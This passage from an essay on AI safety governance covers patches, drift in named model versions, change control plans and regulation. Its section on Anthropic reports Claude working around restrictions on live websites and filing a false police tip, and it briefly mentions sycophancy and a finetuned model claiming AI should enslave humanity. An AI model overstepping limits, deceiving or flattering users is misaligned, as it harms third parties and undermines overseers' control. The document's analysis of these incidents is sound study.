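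The method requires a second model that already behaves more safely. Ideally, the patch P would make the flawed model's predictions match the safer model's as closely as possible, by minimising the average over many prompts x of:

KL(q(· | x) ‖ p(· | P, x))

Here q and p are the probabilities that the safer and flawed models give to each possible next word. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are and is zero when they are identical. Developers often can't see another model's probabilities, so Arif and colleagues approximate this goal using only its written answers:

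1. The safer model answers a set of prompts. Training adjusts the patch to make the flawed model more likely to produce the same answers, while its weights stay fixed.
2. Each prompt is paired with a safe answer s from the safer model and an unsafe answer u from the flawed one. Training then adjusts the patch to favour s over u, by minimising −log σ(β[log(p₊(s)/p₀(s)) − log(p₊(u)/p₀(u))]).

In the second step, p₊ and p₀ are the probabilities with and without the patch, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β, usually 0.1 in the experiments, sets how strong the preference is. The researchers discard a pair if the two answers are about equally safe or if the "safe" one is still harmful. They report that the first step alone produces fluent text but only a small gain in safety, and that the second alone makes the writing worse.

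On Llama-2-7B, the patch reduced a toxicity score by 69% and slowed the model's replies by 2.5%. LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable components inside the model, reduced the score by 73% but slowed replies by 24% and used 200 times as many trainable numbers as the patch. This comparison slightly overstates the patch's advantage, since a smaller LoRA version matched its 69% reduction with only about 12 times as many numbers as the patch, though it was almost as slow as the larger version. Patches also reduced gender bias and made three other models refuse harmful requests about as often as their safer counterparts did.

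Patches for different problems interfered with each other. A patch against toxicity reduced Llama-2-7B's toxic rate from 100% to 43% on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The researchers tried several ways of adding a correction for gender bias.

| Method | Toxic rate | Gender bias score |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100% | 0.66 |
| Toxicity patch only | 43% | 0.70 |
| Average of the two separate patches | 100% | 0.60 |
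| Second patch trained and added after the first | 83% | 0.15 |
| One patch trained on toxicity, then on both problems | 58% | 0.03 |

The best method for both problems still lost part of the earlier reduction in toxicity. Arif and colleagues conclude that joining patches end to end can combine their effects, but the 83% toxic rate is poor support for that. A developer that released a patch for each new flaw could gradually undo its earlier fixes, so it would have to retest for every old flaw with each release.

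The experiments used small open models, most with seven to nine billion weights, so they can't establish how well the method would work on today's largest models. Patched models held up as well as the safer models against several attacks that adapt to a model's replies, but the researchers say that stronger attacks remain an open question. They present patches as a supplement to full safety training.

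A developer that already has a safer version of its model will usually do better to release it. A patch is more useful for customers who have pinned an old version, because it could correct one fault without forcing them to switch models. It could also help people who run downloaded weights, if they chose to install it.

### Restrictions at Waymo and Anthropic

Two restrictions in the autumn of 2026 show how narrow an interim measure can be. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that the company knew of no collisions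 or injuries from these events.

This is a use restriction, and under California's order Waymo could not decide on its own when its cars were ready to return there. The company still provides more than half a million rides a week. By its own analysis, its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is right, stopping every ride could have caused more injuries than it prevented, because many passengers would have gone back to human-driven cars.

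*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". An interim measure can't prevent harm until somebody notices the problem, so faster detection would have helped more here than a faster response.

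Cutting off internet access was an easy and reliable way to keep test runs from reaching real websites. It did not address similar behaviour by agents outside the tests, and it may have made the tests less informative, because an agent that can visit only imitation websites has more clues that it is being tested. Anthropic therefore has a reason to replace the suspension, for example with access to a short list of sites whose owners have agreed to take part.

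### How soon people exploit a flaw

How long a fix can safely wait depends partly on how soon someone will exploit the flaw. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded vulnerabilities in ordinary software by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase from 2025 to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

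If attackers keep exploiting 1.4% of vulnerabilities, the number they exploit would still rise with the total, from fewer than 700 of last year's to about 1,400 of this year's. Repairs aren't keeping up with discoveries either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed a public list of flaws Anthropic had found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

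If defenders could tell which flaws attackers would choose, most fixes could wait. Suppose a method flags 10% of flaws as urgent and catches 90% of those that attackers later exploit. Out of 1,000 flaws, attackers would exploit 14, and the method would flag 100, including about 13 of those 14. The other 900 could wait for a normal release, but attackers would exploit one or two of them.

The 1.4% figure shouldn't be applied to flaws in AI models. It counts separate, recorded defects in software, many of them in products that few people use or in places that attackers can't easily reach. Anyone who can type can try to exploit a flaw in a popular chatbot, and thousands of different wordings may exploit the same weakness, so it isn't clear what to count as one flaw. Some model flaws need no attacker, such as the sycophancy in one version of GPT-4o, which began flattering people as soon as they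 used it.

The percentage also doesn't measure how quickly attacks begin. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier attacks, but not a new kind of attack. This adds to the case for fixing ordinary software sooner, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly people find ways to misuse a model.

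A developer that runs its own AI model can partly make up for this lack of data by searching the conversations it is allowed to keep, whereas a company that sells software often can't see what happens on its customers' computers. If staff find 30 successful uses of a flaw in a random 1% of a week's conversations, there were probably between 2,000 and 4,300 that week. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 300.

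This gives the upper limit that the NRC's estimate lacked, as long as staff can recognise the misuse. The limit applies only to the week they searched, and attackers may start using the flaw the day after. For a flaw that could help someone make a weapon, even one use in 300 might be catastrophic, so the developer should restrict the model immediately even if the search finds nothing.

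## Systems that change continuously

A developer can only approve, test or restrict a version of its service if it knows which version is running. That is harder to know when the service changes every day, or every time somebody uses it.

### Four kinds of continuous change

The most familiar kind of continuous change is a rapid series of separate releases. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that AI companies update their models many times a year. Each release replaces one version with another, and the developer can keep a copy of both.

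Some changes reach customers unannounced. A developer, or another company that hosts the model, may switch to new hardware, store the weights with fewer digits or edit the system prompt, sometimes without its own managers knowing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran with an altered system prompt on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

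A service can also change because its memory grows. ChatGPT can keep notes about each user, and a company's agent may search a collection of documents that staff add to daily. Chatbots that search the web can also use pages published that morning. In all these cases, the answers may change even though the weights stay the same.

In online learning, a model's weights change as it learns from the data it encounters in use. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes this from retraining between deployments, which produces an ordinary new release. Large language models mostly don't learn online yet. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes training on data prepared in advance as the usual practice and proposes learning from use as an alternative. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on a fixed collection of real conversations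 and leaves continual updating as a future step.

Companies that use reinforcement learning in other products tend to confine it to one component. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Meta's bidding system, in which the learning software adjusts an existing controller's settings and only the adjusted controller goes into service. Major AI services therefore already undergo the first three kinds of change, while online learning of a general-purpose model's weights is mainly a research topic.

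### Whether approval lapses at once

Continuous updating seems to break the comparison with plants, for the following reason.

1. Approval applies to a fixed configuration.
2. A continuously changing service has no fixed configuration.

Therefore, approval lapses as soon as somebody gives it.

The second premise is true of some kinds of change and false of others.

| Kind of change | Is there a fixed configuration? | When approval lapses |
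|---|---|---|
| Frequent releases | Yes, until the next release | At the next release |
| Unannounced changes | Yes, but customers can't tell which one | At a moment customers don't know about |
| Growing memory | The weights are fixed, but each user's memory is different | Gradually, and separately for each user |
| Online learning | Only until the next update to the weights | Within minutes or hours |

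Frequent releases take a lot of work to review, but reviewers always have a definite version to examine. Unannounced changes are mainly a problem for customers, who may keep relying on tests of a version that no longer exists. The developer can avoid this by recording every change and telling customers about it.

Memory is harder to review because a service with hundreds of millions of users has hundreds of millions of configurations, too many for anyone to check. A developer can instead review the rules for what the model may store, and test the model with a wide range of memories, including misleading ones.

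Even a model that learns online passes through a series of fixed states, which the developer could save. A trillion weights at two bytes each take 2 terabytes, so hourly copies would need 48 terabytes a day, which a large developer could afford. The obstacle is testing, because if a full evaluation takes eight days and the weights change every hour, the model will have changed 192 times before the results arrive.

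The first premise is also doubtful, because plants don't meet it. Pipes corrode, catalysts wear out and operators adjust temperatures while a plant runs. Suppose a vessel's wall is 20 mm thick, loses 0.5 mm a year and must stay at least 15 mm thick. It would reach that limit in ten years. Engineers can approve the vessel for several years of use without approving each new thickness, provided somebody measures the wall well before then. Their approval covers a range of conditions and depends on later measurements. A developer could approve a changing AI service in the same way if it knew what to measure.

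### Creeping change in plants

Engineers worry about changes that nobody decides to make. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) defines creeping change as small, gradual changes that are unseen and unplanned but can add up to a significant one. Management of change reviews can miss creeping change because no one submits a proposal.

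The Chemical Engineer's *A new hazard identification methodology can identify creeping changes* gives the example of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that was flying over Afghanistan with a crew of 14 on 2 September 2006. Smoke and flames appeared about 90 seconds after it finished refuelling in the air, and six minutes later it exploded. The article says creeping change may partly or wholly explain this accident and several others, including the Texas City explosion. This claim is broad, because almost any old system has changed gradually in some way before it fails.

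Plants look for creeping change by reviewing the whole process periodically, even if nobody has proposed a modification. OSHA's rule requires them to update their hazard analysis at least every five years. The Energy Institute's method gives the review team keywords to prompt them to think about slow changes in the equipment and the organisation. Organisational changes matter because a plant can lose experienced staff one at a time without anyone assessing the total effect.

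A repeated review can become a formality. In a HAZOP study, a team works through a process asking what would happen if, say, the flow or temperature were wrong. *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* reports that once a unit has had at least two of these studies, further ones by the usual method find progressively fewer new risks. The article describes a "Delta HAZOP", which concentrates on what has changed since the last study. It is meant to supplement management of change, not replace it.

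AI developers need a similar comparison with the past. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple measure of how much a system's behaviour changes between versions t and t+1:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request and g is the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. D is the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh one. A high D isn't necessarily bad, since the update may have corrected mistakes, but people should look at the requests whose type of outcome changed. Testers also have to score the content of the answers, because if a correct answer becomes a dangerous one, D counts both as the same type of outcome.

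As with flattery, small changes can add up, so the developer also needs to calculate D between the current version and the last one that had a full review. If 1% of outcomes change each week, independently and without changing back, about 41% will have changed after a year (1 − 0.99⁵²), even though each weekly comparison shows only 1%.

### Measurements of named models

Customers and researchers have found several cases in which a model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. Kirgis and colleagues tested how ChatGPT models responded to simulated users with delusions or conspiracy theories. They compared their results from October 2025 with results from August for the same 14 opening prompts. In August, gpt-5-chat-latest showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October, the ratio had roughly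 reversed. The equivalent model for GPT-4o had hardly changed.

The GPT-5 name is an alias, so OpenAI could point it at a new version, and that version behaved much better. Anyone still relying on the August results two months later would have been wrong about how GPT-5 behaved. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, so testing a model through one route is not enough to approve it for the other.

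Pinned versions should be more stable, but their behavior may still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) compared answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August under the same fixed identifier. When low-effort reasoning was requested, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of trials in June and in none in August. With reasoning switched off, the order of the options swayed its answers about half as much in August, while another bias stayed the same to three decimal places. The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary medicine.

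Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but says the surrounding software, which routes requests and runs safety classifiers, may change and cause "minor differences". Huang found no notice of these changes and couldn't tell what had caused them. The estimate for the order effect comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, but the disappearance of low-effort reasoning is too large to attribute to chance.

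Other evidence is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a pinned version of GPT-4o to evaluate agents that adapt to its judgments. A measure of its influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. A fault in the experiment's own software could also produce eight identical zeros, although the researchers checked that the protocol and model name had not changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests that the infrastructure behind Claude Sonnet 4 may have silently changed, because some database code passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. A single failure is weak evidence, since models often give different answers to the same request.

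Some pinned models appear stable. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) gave 164 programming problems to a fixed version of GPT-5.4 in April and May 2026 and again in August, and found no strong evidence of change. This is reassuring about the model's programming, but the test did not measure which requests the model refuses.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored for changes on a much larger scale, sending the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one company's online access point for one model). They recorded the probabilities the model gave to its most likely first words. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the researchers looked for sudden, lasting shifts in the averages. In tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. It costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $146 or more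 for two earlier methods.

Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Two companies said they could not share details, and two didn't reply.

The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. Most endpoints don't return probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) demonstrates, on 131 endpoints, a method that doesn't need them. The method finds prompts for which two answers are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change to the model changes which one is more likely.

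A chatbot's answers can change even when no one has changed the model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that chatbots' scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. After 25 days, the scores that several models gave to presidential actions had moved by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points, compared with differences of 0.67 to 0.88 points between models on the same day. Model updates could explain some of the movement over time, but so could changes in the news, because the chatbots were able to search the web.

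Researchers can only recognise drift if they know how much an unchanged model varies. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, therefore compares a model with itself before comparing it with a changed version. Chen, Zaharia and Zou's study of the 2023 GPT models found that the same version gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions, depending on the model. A D of 5% could then be a real change in one model and noise in another.

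Kaplan also found a kind of drift that ordinary tests would miss. He trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model answered questions about self-interest and similar tendencies as well as a model trained only on correct advice. But when he switched off its reasoning, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. This makes Huang's finding more worrying, because an unannounced reduction in a model's reasoning could expose hidden faults of this kind, though nothing suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had any.

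### Approving a range of changes in advance

A regulator can approve limits within which a developer may change a system, instead of approving each update separately. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI, through what it calls a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that the manufacturer can then make the approved modifications without getting separate authorisation for each significant change.

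According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should have three parts:

1. a description of the planned modifications
2. the method for developing, validating and implementing them
3. an assessment of their impact

Suppose a device looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. In the first part, the manufacturer might propose retraining the device on images from new scanner models. In the second, the manufacturer would specify where the images will come from, how it will keep the test images separate from the training images, and how many strokes the new version has to detect. In the third, it would discuss what could go wrong, such as better results on new scanners but worse results on old ones.

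The plan doesn't cover every change the manufacturer might later want to make. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that some modifications still require a new submission. For example, using the stroke software to look for tumours would fall outside the plan because it would change the device's purpose. Releasing a version that failed the agreed tests would also fall outside the plan.

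The FDA published its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 18 August 2025 and an earlier version in December 2024 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*).

These plans address the argument about lapsing approval. The FDA approves a set of possible versions and a procedure for choosing among them, so its approval remains valid when the manufacturer moves from one version to another and lapses only when a change goes beyond the plan. The plan is like a plant's reviewed operating limits, except that the manufacturer also has to pass a test before each change.

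### European and Californian rules on modified systems

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. Before selling such a system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under Recital 128, this includes any change that may affect compliance, such as new software architecture, and any change to the system's intended purpose.

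The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning in use. Under Article 43.4, changes to such a system are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Online learning is therefore legal even in high-risk uses, provided somebody has assessed its limits.

The main difference from the American plans is that the AI Act lets providers of most high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, whereas the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan. A provider could therefore set itself generous limits, and outsiders might examine them only after something went wrong.

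An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically a high-risk system, so the rule on substantial modification won't cover most of its updates even after those dates.

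California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, does apply to the largest general-purpose models, covering developers of those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report is due at or before deployment (National Law Review) and includes the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses (ZwillGen, a law firm).

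SB 53 requires disclosure but not approval, and it doesn't define how large a modification has to be to count as substantial. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide this. They should compare each update with the last version they reported on, so that small changes can't add up to a substantial one without being reported.

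### A filter that retrains every week

A developer could write its own change control plan for a filter. The service in the earlier example receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its filter misses 5% of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Attackers keep changing their wording, so the developer wants to retrain the filter every week.

Under the plan, the filter may miss no more than 7% of harmful requests and block no more than 1.5% of harmless ones. At those limits, seven harmful requests would get through each day instead of five, and the filter would block about 15,000 harmless requests instead of 10,000. Staff may retrain the filter on newly labelled requests, but they need a full review to change the definition of a harmful request or what happens to blocked requests.

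Each week, staff test the new filter on 2,000 harmful requests, half from the original review and half from the past month. To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 7%, they can accept no more than 120 misses, or 6%. A filter that still missed 5% would fail this test by chance about once a year. Staff also test the new filter on 20,000 harmless requests, of which it may block about 270.

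To find the recent harmful requests, staff need a method that doesn't rely on the current filter, such as having a slower and more thorough model reread old traffic. A sample drawn only from requests the filter had blocked would leave out everything it had missed, so the estimated miss rate would be far too low. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the slower model would have to read about ten million requests, or ten days' traffic, to find 1,000.

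| Event | What happens | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| The new filter passes | Staff release it in stages | Operations staff, and customers through a dated changelog |
| The new filter fails | The current filter stays in service | Operations and safety staff |
| Two new filters fail in a row | Retraining stops until reviewers find the cause | The head of safety |
| The new filter and the originally approved one treat more than 2% of the original test requests differently | The filter needs a full review, even if its error rates are acceptable | The head of safety and the original reviewers |
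| The filter in service exceeds a limit | Staff return to an earlier filter that meets the limits, or restrict the service | Everyone above, plus any regulator that requires a report |

Stopping after two failures prevents staff from retraining and retesting a filter until it passes by luck. A filter that actually missed 7% of harmful requests would have just under a 5% chance of passing one test, but a better than even chance of passing at least one of twenty.

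Keeping the current filter isn't always safe, because it may also miss more than 7% of the recent requests if attackers have found a new wording that works. Staff should therefore test it alongside its replacement each week. If both fail, the developer needs an interim measure, such as sending borderline requests to a second filter.

### Whether limits can work for a general-purpose model

The filter and the stroke detector are easy cases because each has one job and two kinds of mistake. Critics can reasonably object that nobody could write such limits for a general-purpose model, which has no fixed list of jobs. Training can also change behaviour it was not meant to change. Kaplan cites research by Betley and colleagues in which a model was trained to write insecure code, and its answers to unrelated questions then included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. Limits on the quality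 of its code would not have covered those answers.

Testers also can't rely on a simple warning sign. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports in its title that no single signal predicts, for every update, which answers will get worse. In Kaplan's experiments, the harm was concentrated in a few tendencies, so a score averaged over all the questions would have missed it.

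Developers can still set limits for particular hazards, such as how often a model helps with weapons or encourages a delusion. Exceeding a limit would be a good reason to stop an update, but staying within all of them would be much weaker evidence that it was safe, because the update might still cause a kind of harm that nobody had measured. Kaplan's method would also miss a rise in dangerous answers from one in a million to one in 100,000, because it can reliably detect only shifts of a few percentage points or more.

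The objection therefore holds against plans that would let a developer retrain a general-purpose model's weights without a full review, but not against plans for filters, thresholds or the rules for storing memories, where developers can list the possible mistakes and count them. Companies that use reinforcement learning in their products already tend to draw a similar line.

If developers want general-purpose models to learn online, they can separate the copy that learns from the copy that answers users. The learning copy could change every hour. Every few weeks, developers would save its weights, fully evaluate that version and release it if it passed. Users would get the improvements a few weeks late, but they would always be using a tested version.
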